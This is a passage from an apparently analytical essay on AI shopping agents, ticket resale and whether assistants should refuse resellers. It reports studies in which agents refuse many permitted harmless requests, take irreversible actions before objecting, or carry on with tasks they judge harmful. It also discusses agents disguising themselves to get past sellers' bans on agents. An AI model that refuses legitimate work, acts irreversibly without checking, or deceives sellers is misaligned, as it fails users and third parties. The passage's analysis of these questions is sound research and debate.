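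In the post's example, a fan asks for Taylor Swift tickets in Los Angeles if the price drops below $200. A reseller who expects the price to recover to $300 could give the same instruction. The ticket has already left the primary sale, so the reseller isn't taking a cheap seat that the organiser meant for a fan. The purchase might still cause another fan to miss a bargain, particularly one who checks prices by hand twice a day.

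XP and eBay both depend on resale, but XP lets outside agents complete purchases and eBay bans them. A company's policy on agents is therefore not a reliable sign of its attitude to resale.

### What would identifying agents let a seller enforce?

Sellers can only apply rules about agents to the agents they recognise, which currently gives developers a reason to disguise theirs. Williams-Sonoma, for example, requires automated tools to identify themselves and refuses those without permission. An agent without permission is therefore turned away if it identifies itself, but may get through if it looks like an ordinary browser.

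Identification would be more attractive if sellers used it to set fair limits instead of refusing service. A seller could use it to learn which company's agent is calling, what the user has authorised, and who the user is.

Signed requests can show a shop which company's agent is contacting it. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its agent signs each request to a shop with the secret key, and the shop checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key, so the shop can be confident that a request came from, for example, Muse. It could then let Muse check for tables once a minute and block unsigned software that checks every second. But this kind of signature doesn't identify the Muse user, so forty orders from one person could look the same as forty orders from forty people.

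A record of the user's authorisation includes the limits of the agent's task, such as four tickets for Friday at no more than $100 each. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that communicate these limits to sellers and help show that an agent isn't impersonating anyone. The record is useful if the user later denies having wanted the tickets, but it doesn't prevent a user who wants forty tickets from authorising ten separate orders of four.

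To enforce one purchase per person, the seller needs a credential tied to a person. A bank or payment company could verify the customer once, then give the ticket site a code for that customer. The code would stay the same if the customer changed cards, accounts or agents, so the site could count all their purchases together. Other shops could receive different codes, which would stop them from combining their records. Single-use card numbers make purchase limits harder to enforce, and the code would partly solve this because the payment company knows who is behind each number even when the shop doesn't.

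The Maryland broker accused of using 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert would have needed at least 46 buyers to stay within the six-ticket limit. A broker can open 46 accounts from a desk, but under a reliable system of this kind it would have to find and pay 46 people to lend their identities. That would reduce the broker's profit but not necessarily eliminate it. Elite Events already recruited real people to buy tickets for it.

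The system would stop the user who wants forty tickets from inventing relatives or using their accounts without their knowledge, but not from persuading real relatives to approve orders with their own credentials. It would also fail if one customer could get separate codes from three banks, so the ticket site would have to match codes from different issuers or accept codes from only one.

The limit also has to apply to people who buy without an agent. Otherwise a reseller could place one order through an agent and nine more in an ordinary browser. Fans who have never used an agent would therefore have to prove their identity too, which may exclude people without a bank account or the right documents. Whoever issues the credentials would also get a record of where people shop. These burdens are harder to justify for a free restaurant reservation than for a stadium show that would otherwise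 sell out to brokers.

Even a perfect credential wouldn't show whether a buyer plans to resell. An agent can present a valid signature, authorisation and personal code whether it is buying four tickets to list at double the price or four for a family outing, so the ticket site has no reason to refuse either order.

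## Can an agent tell that its user means to resell?

A buyer's own agent has more information than a ticket site, which has an order, a payment card and perhaps a verified name. The agent has read the request, and it may also have access to the user's email, calendar and shopping accounts. Sometimes the user states an intent to resell, for example by asking the agent to buy four tickets and list them at double the face value. But many users give no reason for a purchase, and then the agent has to rely on indirect signs.

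### What an agent can observe

| What the agent observes | Why it suggests resale | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user talks about selling the tickets | It may be a plain statement of the plan | The user is joking, or means to sell only a spare |
| An order for the most tickets allowed | Resellers want as many as they can get | The user has a family of four |
| Tickets to several events on one night | Nobody can attend them all | The user is buying for friends, or expects to miss out on most of them |
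| A request to use other people's accounts | It gets round the purchase limit | Relatives asked the user to buy for them |
| Questions about resale prices | The user is estimating a profit | The user is deciding whether to buy now or wait for a cheaper resale ticket |
| Past listings on a resale site | The user has resold before | The user fell ill before the last concert |
| Access to a seller account | The agent could list the tickets | The user sells old clothes and connected every account at once |

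The details of a request can strengthen or weaken a sign of resale. Anyone buying a toy may ask where it is cheapest, but a user who also asks where it sells for the most is probably planning to sell it. A user who wants tables at three restaurants on Friday may be keeping their options open, but one who wants every Friday table at a single restaurant can't be planning to eat at all of them.

Other signs are weak evidence, even if the agent looks closely. Leslie and Sorensen found that people mostly resold the best seats, but fans want the best seats too. A user who asks about resale prices after buying may have fallen ill and be unable to go.

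### Why a fairly good sign is usually wrong

Suppose 1,000 people ask their agents for concert tickets, and 20 of them plan to resell. The agents look for some mix of large orders and questions about resale prices, which identifies 80% of the resellers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The agents therefore flag 16 resellers and 49 of the 980 other users, so only about one in four flagged users is a reseller.

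The sign is 16 times as common among resellers as among other users, which sounds impressive. But there are 49 other users for every reseller. Bayes' rule combines the two figures:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (rate among resellers ÷ rate among others)

Here that is 1/49 × 16, or about one reseller to three other users.

Agents can flag resellers much more accurately with a rarer sign. If half of the resellers show it but only one in a thousand other users does, the agents flag ten resellers and about one other person. About nine in ten of their flags are then correct, but they miss the other ten resellers.

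The figure of 20 in 1,000 is invented but plausible. In Britain, resale tickets in 2019 equalled 5 to 6% of primary sales, according to Music Week's *UK government proposes price cap on secondary tickets as industry consultation launches*. Dork's *Ticketmaster cancels thousands of Oasis reunion tickets in bot purchase crackdown* puts the share for Oasis's British shows at about 4%, or 50,000 tickets. Some of the resellers must have been fans whose plans had changed. Brokers also buy far more tickets each than fans do, so their share of buyers is smaller than their share of tickets.

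The share of resellers will be higher for some events. If 200 of the 1,000 users were resellers, the combination of large orders and price questions would flag 160 resellers and 40 others, so four in five flagged users would be resellers. An order for four seats is therefore more likely to be for resale when the show is certain to sell out than when the theatre is usually half empty.

Agents could also wait for two weak signs before flagging anyone. If each sign had the 80% and 5% rates and the two were independent, agents would flag about 13 resellers and two or three other users. But such signs tend to occur together in innocent people too. A parent organising a big family outing may order the maximum and also ask what spare tickets would fetch. If half of the 49 wrongly flagged users also showed the second sign, only about a third of the people with both signs would be resellers.

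### Why the method is better evidence than the quantity

Signs in how a user wants to get tickets are more likely to be ones that ordinary buyers rarely show. Many fans want four good seats, but few need to pose as ten customers. Someone who wants forty tickets to resell when the limit is four has to get around the limit, for example by using several accounts. They can easily avoid mentioning resale prices, but it is harder for them to do without the extra accounts.

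Innocent people sometimes use several accounts. In a letter to two senators, Live Nation (2025) mentioned "countless families, friends groups, church groups" who had done so to see a favourite artist. The company was defending itself against the FTC's lawsuit and had a reason to stress such cases, but they surely exist. If one innocent user in fifty asked the agent to use a relative's account, about 20 of the 980 innocent users would do so. If ten resellers made the same request, two-thirds of the people making it would be innocent.

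The agent has to look at what the user wants done with the accounts. Logging in to a husband's account for a second chance at two seats is common, so it is only weak evidence of resale. If the site refuses a fifth ticket and the user then asks the agent to open ten new accounts, each with its own card and email address, the evidence is much stronger, because few fans are likely to ask for that.

The agent also doesn't need to be right about resale in such a case, because it can see that the order evades the limit even if all forty tickets are for friends.

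Someone who buys four tickets in their own name to resell shows none of these signs. The agent will usually learn of that plan only if the user mentions it.

### How well do models infer a purpose?

Recent studies test whether language models can work out what a user wants and whether agents stop when they should, but none tests resale.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) most directly tests whether models can infer a person's unstated goals. The researchers gave models a person's plan for a simulated task and asked them to work out the real goals behind it. Results varied widely, with Alibaba's Qwen identifying 88% of the goals in a problem about rovers and Google's Gemma identifying 47% in one about satellites. Some wrong answers seem to have left out goals, and others added goals the person didn't have, as an agent would if it mistook a fan for a reseller. No model asked the person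 a question without being told to.

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models as agents that could use tools such as web search and a shopping cart in a simulated environment. The models were given 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones, and the harmful requests varied in how openly they revealed their purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 78% of the harmful tasks and 8% of the harmless ones, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 39% and 2% respectively. Models generally refused less often as the purpose became harder to see.

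About 98% of the tasks GPT-5 refused in that test were harmful, but so were most of the tasks in the test. If an agent with the same two rates handled the 1,000 ticket requests, it would refuse about 16 resellers and 82 other people, so only about one refusal in six would be correct.

One version of Qwen refused 74% of the harmful tasks and none of the 60 harmless ones. But 60 tasks are too few to show that it has the very low error rate an agent would need. A model that wrongly refused 1% of harmless requests would still accept all 60 more than half the time. At that rate, an agent handling the 1,000 ticket requests would turn away ten fans along with 15 resellers.

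The study also suggests that agents can recognise a bad purpose and carry on anyway. When Ma and colleagues asked the models separately whether the harmful tasks might do harm, the models almost always judged that they would. The agents also tended to decide at the start whether to go ahead and not to reconsider as they worked. That would be a serious weakness in a ticket sale, because a user may ask for a second account only after the first order has reached the purchase limit.

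*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether agents notice a reason to stop, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair, while the other contains a single change that should make it refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets every pair wrong. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the models scored below 50%.

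Some agents in that study acted first and objected afterwards. For example, an agent might cancel a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Similarly, an agent might realize that its user plans to resell only after buying non-refundable tickets, when it is too late to undo the purchase. But the changes in these tasks were mostly problems such as missing details, failed tools and conflicting evidence, which are easier to define than a suspicious motive.

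Models seem to infer a user's motives even when not asked to. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a model's internal estimate of whether the user meant harm predicted whether it would refuse, and that changing this estimate changed how often the model refused the same request.

Context matters most when a request could be either harmless or harmful. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) gave eight models 150 cybersecurity requests, a third plainly harmless, a third ambiguous and a third high-risk. The models nearly always helped with the harmless requests, but their answers to the ambiguous ones depended on what had happened earlier in the conversation. An order for four tickets is similarly ambiguous, so an agent might treat it differently depending on what the user had asked for earlier.

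### How often do models turn away honest users?

Even recent models refuse a fair number of harmless requests. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on long simulated jobs in fields such as finance and software operations, averaging nearly 15 turns each. It counted an over-refusal when an agent refused a permitted task or imposed restrictions that seriously hindered it. Over-refusal rates ranged from 7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3.

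Cybersecurity is a closer parallel to resale, because an honest user and a dishonest one may ask for the same thing. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) uses 430 software flaws to test models on requests that range from explaining a flaw to turning it into a working attack. Five of the seven closed models tested refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rarely refused anything.

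Even if an agent refused harmless ticket orders at the lower of those rates, it would turn away 274 of the 980 people who weren't resellers in order to stop 20 who were.

People also find such cases hard. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts rate how much an answer to each borderline request would help an attacker. Any two experts' ratings agreed on whether a request was safe or risky 82% of the time. Concertgoers asked whether someone buying four front-row seats is a reseller would probably agree less often, since they would have even less information.

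An honest explanation may or may not help the user. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that models often answered a seemingly harmless question when the user gave a good reason for asking, and held back when the reason was bad. But in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer networks in an official competition, and found that models refused 12.2% of them. Models refused more often when the request mentioned the student's authorisation (21.8%) than when it did not (11.6%).

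Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something that looked dangerous. To check, the researchers removed the claim of authorisation from those requests and tried them again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have caused some of the refusals, possibly because people who misuse models often claim to be authorised. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But a father who volunteers that his ten tickets are for a birthday party could conceivably look more suspicious to an agent than one who just asks for ten tickets.

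The percentages in these studies probably don't carry over to resale. Developers train models to refuse help with fraud and hacking, whereas reselling four tickets is lawful in most places and OpenAI's usage policies don't mention it. An agent may therefore turn away both fans and resellers at far lower rates than those in the studies. The trade-off is more likely to carry over. If a developer made an agent more suspicious of resale without giving it better evidence, the agent would turn away more fans as well as more resellers.

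### Why better models would not settle it

A more capable model would make better use of the evidence, but some of the evidence doesn't exist when the user places the order. A fan who buys two tickets in March may lose a job in May and need the money. Ordinary concertgoers made almost half of the resales in Leslie and Sorensen's data, and many of them must have meant to go. For other users, whether they mean to resell has no simple answer. A user may buy four tickets to attend with a friend and sell two to pay for the evening, or intend to go unless someone offers $400.

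A user can also hide the plan to resell. They can say that the tickets are for friends, or use one service to buy them and another to sell them, so that each agent sees an ordinary task. Users may split the work this way without meaning to deceive anyone, since many people use different apps for shopping and selling. If resellers learned that agents refused people who mentioned resale, they would soon stop mentioning it, and agents would then mostly catch beginners and people who saw nothing wrong with reselling.

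The agent could ask users whether they plan to resell. If it asked all 1,000 users and half of the 20 resellers told the truth, it would find ten resellers, but it would also question 980 people who had no plan to resell. Few people buying a pair of concert tickets would want a shop assistant to question them like that.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use language models for mental health support, found that both users and clinicians wanted the model to ask what someone meant before refusing to help. In those conversations, users want the model to understand them, which people ordering tickets rarely need. But an agent can still ask some useful questions without accusing anyone. For example, it has to ask who is going if the tickets carry names.

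The agent might learn more by searching the user's email, purchase history and its own memory of past conversations. It could find payments from a resale site, or that the user bought forty tickets last year but attended only one show. It could also find that the user has six relatives who always go to concerts together, which would explain an innocent order. But a user who gave the agent access to their inbox to find a flight confirmation didn't agree to have it look for evidence against them, and the other people whose messages are in the inbox didn't agree to any search.

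More personal information doesn't necessarily lead to better judgements either. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave agents the same tasks with and without a short introduction from the user. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks without an introduction, 38.1% when the user mentioned an office job and a few ordinary hobbies, and 46.0% when the user also mentioned having a mental health condition. None of this information made the tasks more harmful. The harmless tasks were modelled on harmful ones, which may explain the high refusal rate even without an introduction, and the effects across models were modest and not always statistically reliable. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that an agent with a long memory would use only the relevant parts of it.

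### How ticket sellers and regulators spot brokers

Ticketmaster can compare millions of accounts and see what happens to tickets after they are sold, though it can't read what a user told an agent. In its October 2025 letter, Live Nation said that Ticketmaster would limit everyone, including brokers, to one account. Anyone listing tickets on its resale site would need a unique taxpayer number, and brokers couldn't list more tickets than the purchase limit. Ticketmaster would also use AI to identify existing accounts that looked unauthorised, and cancel them unless their holders could show that they were fans.

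If an artist asks, Ticketmaster already searches past orders for tickets obtained with bots or by other improper means. According to the letter, these sweeps regularly catch brokers. Its queues also increasingly favour people who go to events over people who transfer their tickets. A record of attendance is probably better evidence than anything in the table of signs above, but a teenager buying a first concert ticket won't have one.

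Detecting account patterns like those alleged in the REPS case requires seeing many accounts together. A personal agent sees one user's orders, and perhaps only some of them. Its developer could compare orders from different users, but not orders placed through a rival's agent or an ordinary browser.

Base rates cause trouble for sellers too. Live Nation estimated that it might cancel up to 10 million fake accounts out of more than 300 million, or about 3%. If its checks wrongly flagged only one in a thousand genuine accounts, around 290,000 people would have to prove they were real. Medill on the Hill's *Senators unite on need to solve unfair ticketing practices by automated bots* (2026) reports that a Live Nation executive told senators in January 2026 that the company's defences, which by then included identity verification, still couldn't stop bots from driving up resale prices.

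The Oasis reunion tour gave an idea of how mistakes can harm buyers. Ticketmaster cancelled thousands of tickets that it believed bots had bought. Ticketmaster's *Why are tickets being refunded?* explains that it would refund the buyers from 7 February 2025 and void their barcodes, and that anyone who suspected an error should follow the instructions in an email. The Independent's *Look back in anger* reports that several fans said Ticketmaster had mistaken them for bots. The complaints don't show how many cancellations were wrong, but they suggest a new risk for fans who use personal agents, because software really does buy their tickets.

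Regulators would also like to separate fans from brokers by motive. STAR, the trade body for British ticket sellers, distinguishes people who can no longer use their tickets from people who bought them only to resell at a profit. The UK government's *Putting fans first* (2025) describes touting as buying and selling "on a systematic and speculative basis, and at scale". Scale is easy to measure, but whether a purchase was speculative depends on what the buyer intended at the time.

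The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the resale of live events tickets* (2025) sets out plans for a price cap and a limit on how many tickets a person can resell. Both would apply whatever the seller's reason for buying, which avoids the difficulty of determining intent.

A regulator can compare the asking price of tickets with their face value because it can wait for them to go on sale again. An agent has to decide whether to buy the tickets before any listing exists, but if the user later asks the same agent to write the listing, it can make the same comparison.

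## Should an assistant refuse, and if so, which requests?

If an agent buys four tickets and its user resells them at double the price, the user makes the plan and keeps the profit, but the agent's developer supplies the means. Philosophers call it complicity when someone contributes to another person's wrongdoing. How complicit the developer is depends on what it knew, how much its agent contributed and whether it shared the user's aims. If the resale wrongs nobody, as when a user resells discounted toys that the shop still has plenty of, the developer isn't complicit.

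### What does a helper answer for?

Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that some ways of being involved in a wrong are worse than others. They distinguish contributors, who help somebody else do wrong, from co-principals, who carry out part of the wrong themselves. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the example of a bank robbery, where the lookout and the getaway driver are co-principals along with the people holding guns. A researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm that others later misuse is only a contributor and may deserve no blame.

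With the four tickets, the agent places an honest order, and any wrong comes later, when the user sells them, so the developer has at most contributed to it. With the forty tickets, part of the wrong is misleading the organiser, which the agent does each time it enters a relative's name. This puts the developer closer to the getaway driver, although it didn't join in the planning. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly treats a locksmith who breaks into a house as more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to someone who then breaks in.

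Reagle gives Lepora and Goodin's account of a helper's blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted freely, knew they were contributing, and knew the act was wrong. Badness is how serious the wrong is. Contribution covers how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether anyone could reverse it.

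Suppose blame is the product of responsibility and contribution, each scored from 0 to 1, and badness, scored from 0 to 10. Reselling four tickets that a band priced low for its fans might have a badness of 1. The user could have bought them by hand, so the agent's contribution is perhaps 0.3. If the developer knew of the plan but didn't share its purpose, its responsibility is 1 and its blame is 0.3. With the same responsibility, the forty tickets have a badness of 5 and a contribution of 0.9, so the blame is 4.5, or fifteen times as much. If the user with four tickets never hints at reselling them, the developer's responsibility is zero and so is its blame.

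These scores are invented and nobody could measure the real ones, so the formula works better as a checklist. It also can't be quite right, because its second half omits badness, so sharing a petty aim adds as much blame as sharing a murderous one.

Under Lepora and Goodin's account, it is enough that a helper should have known, and a developer can hardly plead ignorance when a user has explicitly told its system the plan. If the user says nothing, the developer knows only that some of its customers resell, much as a van-hire firm knows that some of its vans will carry stolen goods. Anthropic holds that if the user lies, at least part of the responsibility shifts to the user.

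An assistant's developer usually doesn't share the reseller's purpose. Meta plans to take a cut of Muse's transactions, but it would earn the same from a fan as from a reseller. A developer that advertised a tool for finding tickets to resell, or took a share of the markup, would be much more involved in the reselling.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who helps with a wrong must make a difference to the outcome to be accountable for it. Christopher Kutz thinks not. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes Kutz's example of the firebombing of Dresden by 1,000 Allied planes. The same number of people would have died if 999 had flown, so each crew could say that it changed nothing. Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in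 collective wrongdoing*, extends this to people who take part knowingly.

Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that every accomplice makes a causal contribution, but makes it through the main wrongdoer's actions.

A company that sells a general tool isn't clearly taking part in a reseller's project, so Kutz's principle may not apply to it. Lawson's version is more likely to apply if the reseller tells the developer's system the plan and it helps anyway. For Gardner, it matters whether the agent changed what the reseller did.

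### Would another tool do it anyway?

A developer might say that refusing is pointless because the user will go elsewhere. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* argues that an act with bad consequences is wrong even if someone else would have done it. This argument is too hasty, since an act's consequences depend on what would have happened without it. But the article also points out that people tend to use the "somebody else will" excuse when they have something to gain, as a developer paid for each purchase does.

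The excuse also assumes that a replacement cancels the whole effect of refusing. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticises the same assumption about jobs. When someone turns down a post, the person who takes it leaves a different post open, and so on.

Suppose a developer refuses 100 resellers who want four tickets each. Seventy use another tool or buy by hand, and thirty give up, which frees 120 tickets. Other resellers buy 80 of those, leaving 40 for fans. Those resellers then have less money for the next show, so fans get a few more seats there. The refusal does help fans, but they gain far fewer than the 400 tickets the refused resellers wanted.

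The excuse that other assistants would help resellers anyway is weakest for the largest developers. Muse, Grok, ChatGPT and Instinct together placed 96% of the agent orders that Forter recorded in the last full week of November. If each of their developers helps resellers because the other three would, the excuse is circular.

It is much stronger where users can switch to an open-weight model, because the ones Saebo and colleagues tested rarely refused anything. Some researchers have good reasons for wanting more agents to run outside companies' control. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues for agents that serve only their users and run on the user's own hardware or an encrypted private cloud. A developer couldn't easily enforce a rule about resale there.

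Professional brokers can afford to set up such a model, so refusals would fall mostly on amateurs, who made almost half of the resales in Leslie and Sorensen's data. If refusals drove amateurs out and brokers took their tickets, fans would gain little. That is a good reason not to expect refusals to fix the ticket market, but it gives a developer little reason to help with fraud. A locksmith can likewise decline to open a stranger's house even though burglars can break in without his help.

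### Does one purchase make a difference?

A reseller who buys four seats at a sold-out show can keep up to four fans from getting a seat at face value. The reseller may feel that this changes nothing, because four seats are only 0.008% of a 50,000-seat stadium and buying them barely affects the market. The philosopher Jonathan Glover calls this kind of mistake a size illusion, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019). Similarly, a small gift won't end a famine, but it may make a large difference to one person by saving their life.

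Other harms are harder to divide. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred villagers each have a hundred beans for lunch, and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice a single missing bean, yet the villagers go hungry. Glover counts each bandit as having taken a whole lunch. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects that a person's share of a group's harm doesn't show what would have changed if that person had acted differently. He still thinks consequences can explain what is wrong in such cases, because he denies that each act makes no difference.

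Agents that constantly check booking sites are more like the bandits. One such agent won't make a restaurant give up online booking, but thousands might. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raised this type of problem in 2024, before personal agents were common, in a chapter on what happens to society when many assistants each follow their own user's interests.

A developer can't argue that a single purchase makes little difference, because it decides what its agent will do for everyone who sends a similar request. Anthropic describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", and suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would do harm. Others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the harm is small or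 the benefit to the other senders is large.

Suppose 1% of Muse's 3 million weekly users ask for concert tickets in a given week, and 2% of those plan to resell four tickets each. That makes 600 resellers and 2,400 tickets. If Meta refused everyone who showed the weak signs of resale described earlier, which appear in 80% of resellers and 5% of other people, it would stop 480 resellers and turn away 1,470 other people. With a larger user base, an assistant that didn't refuse would help more resellers, but one that did would also turn away more people who weren't reselling.

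The numbers are likely to rise. Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, reports that Cheq, which verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold increase in their traffic. Like Forter's multiple, this probably reflects a very low starting point.

### Five policies and six requests

A developer could adopt any of five policies. The table applies each to the six requests, on the assumption that the agent knows what the user has said about the plan and obeys American law under every policy.

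| Request | Help with anything lawful | Refuse all buying for resale | Refuse only circumvention and breaches of limits | Decide by type of good | Help, but slow down, cap and disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tickets, hoping to go | Help | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Four tickets in the user's own name, to list at double | Help | Refuse | Help | Help | Help, and tell the seller that an agent is buying |
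| Forty tickets through relatives' accounts | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Every Friday table, to sell the bookings | Help in most places | Refuse | Help, unless the restaurant limits bookings | Refuse | Book one or two |
| Discounted toys, to sell elsewhere | Help | Refuse | Help, within any limit the shop has set | Help | Help, up to a cap |
| One table, after watching day and night | Help | Help | Depends on whether a ban on agents counts | Help | Help, but check every few minutes |

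The five policies don't differ on the request for two tickets or the request for forty, so the choice between them matters mainly for people who want to resell without cheating and for the diner whose agent runs around the clock.

### Help with anything lawful

No one seems to have defended exactly this rule for shopping agents, but OpenAI has published the closest argument for it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI says the model should write the plan, and considers it a failure if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI expects AI to become as basic to society as the internet's infrastructure, and wants few rules that users can't override.

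On this view, people who dislike resale should persuade a legislature to restrict it, as they did in Ireland. A legislature answers to voters, while a developer that refuses lawful trades makes a rule for millions of people who never chose it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that Claude's users hold very different values and that Anthropic concedes its own framework is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

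Refusing these requests would particularly affect small traders. Someone who earns part of their living by buying clearance stock and selling it online can't hire staff to search for bargains, as a large firm can. An agent narrows that gap, so refusing to help would preserve the large firm's advantage.

Loyalty to the user also favours the policy. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that AI agents should have the same duty as human agents to act in the customer's interest, not their developer's. *Build Agent Advocates* warns that platforms could use agents for "more assertively policing user behavior". But both mainly concern companies exploiting their customers, and a duty of loyalty has never allowed a human agent to forge a signature for a client.

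Some lawful requests still do real damage. In most places, an agent following this policy would book every Friday table for a reseller, and the restaurant would lose money on those that didn't sell. The tobacco example doesn't settle this case, because a user still has to carry out a written plan, while an agent that books ten tables has already kept other diners from having them. Anthropic asks Claude to take care when helping with acts that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society", which fairly describes booking these tables.

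### Refuse all purchases for resale

Nobody appears to have argued for this policy in print, so it is included for comparison. It would be simple to announce, and many artists would welcome it. It would also stop agents from drawing people into reselling who would never have learned to write a buying script, which should leave more goods for buyers without agents.

A policy of refusing all purchases for resale would stop a corner shop from using an agent to order its stock. A developer could limit the policy to scarce goods that the user plans to sell at a markup, but the agent would then have to judge whether the goods were about to run out and whether the user was telling the truth. It would mostly refuse users who were honest about their plans.

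Developers would also have trouble explaining the policy alongside their own products. *Machine shall talk to machine* (Chambers, 2026) lists StubHub's launches in ChatGPT in December 2025 and on Claude in April 2026. Under the policy, an assistant would help a fan look for tickets on a resale site but refuse to help anyone supply them. These positions can be consistent, since the fan may have no other way to get in, but a company that benefited from helping buyers while condemning those who supply the tickets would look opportunistic.

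### Refuse only circumvention and breaches of posted limits

Keiwan Wind, who teaches information systems at McMaster University, comes close to defending this policy. In an interview with Isaacs (2026) in *The AI in the line*, Wind says that detecting a bot doesn't answer the ethical question, which depends on who the agent is acting for, how much one person or organisation is acquiring, and whether the automation helps someone take part or gets round the rules of fair access. A person holding 200 places in a queue for a reseller would attract attention at once, but the same behaviour online is almost invisible.

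The buyer's agent can see some of it without guessing at motives. The policy also fits the philosophy of complicity fairly well, since it applies where the agent would deceive the seller directly. And it leaves people free to resell what they bought fairly.

Refusing requests that break a seller's terms makes the developer an enforcer of other companies' rules, and some of those rules have little to do with fairness. A ticket limit spreads a fixed number of seats among more people, but Amazon's block on Muse applies even to a saucepan that Amazon has plenty of. If developers enforced every term that a seller posted, a dominant shop could ban rival agents and the rivals would have to enforce the ban themselves.

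A developer that enforced only the terms it considered fair would instead be judging sellers while having a financial interest in finding every ban on agents unfair. One possible test is whether other buyers lose when the agent ignores the rule. They lose when it exceeds a ticket limit, but not when it buys the saucepan. Resy's objection to hundreds of checks an hour falls in between, because constant checking disadvantages people who look for a table by hand.

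That test identifies which rules are worth enforcing for other buyers' sake. It doesn't give agents a right to ignore the other rules, since a site can close the account of a user whose agent ignores its ban. Gazetteer SF reported in December 2026 that some users were still finding ways around such blocks. An agent should at least warn its user that the account could be closed before trying to get around one.

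The policy also does not protect restaurants that have never set a booking limit. Small restaurants may not expect anyone to book every table, and a rule that protects only sellers who wrote the right terms will favour those with lawyers.

### Stricter rules for reservations and public appointments

Another policy could let an agent buy tickets and trainers freely, but book restaurant tables only in reasonable numbers and public appointments only for a named person who would attend. The agent would refuse to help sell restaurant bookings or public appointments. This policy, too, seems to have no published defence as a rule for agents, although New York's reservation law and OpenAI's ban on interfering with critical services are partial precedents.

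The harm seems to depend more on the good than on the reseller. Someone who misses a concert is disappointed, while someone who can't get a visa interview may be unable to join their family. Hoarding free bookings also costs a reseller nothing. A limit on quantity suits such bookings because an honest diner rarely needs more than one table on the same night, so an agent can apply it without asking about motives.

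Wind's examples suggest that the list of goods might have to grow. They include campsites, summer camps and children's swimming lessons, where agents could let wealthier people from anywhere compete with local residents, even if nobody resold a place. Wind wants the organisers to reserve some places for local people and to give some weight to applicants' earlier unsuccessful attempts. A developer would struggle to do either, because it doesn't know who else has applied.

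Refusing more kinds of requests would also mean making moral judgements that some users reject. Philosophers don't agree on whether reselling a campsite degrades anything, and it would be odd for a software company to settle the matter. Public appointments are the easiest case for refusal, since governments have already decided that they should be free. Even that rule needs exceptions, because a charity worker who books visa interviews for twenty refugees looks a lot like a reseller until the agent confirms that all twenty are real people who asked for help.

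### Help, but slow down, cap quantities or tell the seller

Developers already use parts of this policy for other purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions action logs, which record what an agent did and why, alongside the confirmation prompts and purchase limits described earlier. Nobody seems to have defended the full policy as an answer to resale, so it too appears here for comparison.

Limiting how many bookings an agent makes and how often it checks for them is appealing mainly because it reduces harm without accusing anyone. A cap of two tables stops a reseller from booking a whole restaurant and barely affects a diner. OpenAI's guidance on side effects, under which models should keep their actions proportionate and reversible where they can, supports this restraint. Slower checking also helps buyers without agents, who lose out to a diner's agent just as they do to a reseller's.

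An agent that slows down puts its user at a large disadvantage if other agents don't do the same. Suppose one agent checks a restaurant's site every five seconds and another every five minutes. If a table appears at a random moment, the slower agent will find it first less than once in a hundred times. It still does far better than a person who looks twice a day, but its owner may well switch to a faster product. If all agents checked every five minutes, their owners would have equal chances, and restaurants would receive a sixtieth of the traffic they would get if all agents checked every five seconds. Developers would have to agree on that limit, or sellers would have to impose it.

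Telling the seller that an agent is buying has a similar drawback where a shop bans agents, because the shop can turn away the agent that discloses itself while a disguised rival may still get through. Wind expects platforms to keep improving their detection and agents to keep improving their deception in response. Disclosure is therefore more promising where sellers admit agents that follow a limit.

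Caps can also be too low for an honest user. A parent with five children needs more than four tickets, and a charity may need fifty toys. The agent could let such users exceed the cap if the seller agrees. None of these measures prevents someone from reselling four tickets at double the price, so anyone who thinks resale is seriously wrong will find the policy too weak.

### Should the agent say why it declines?

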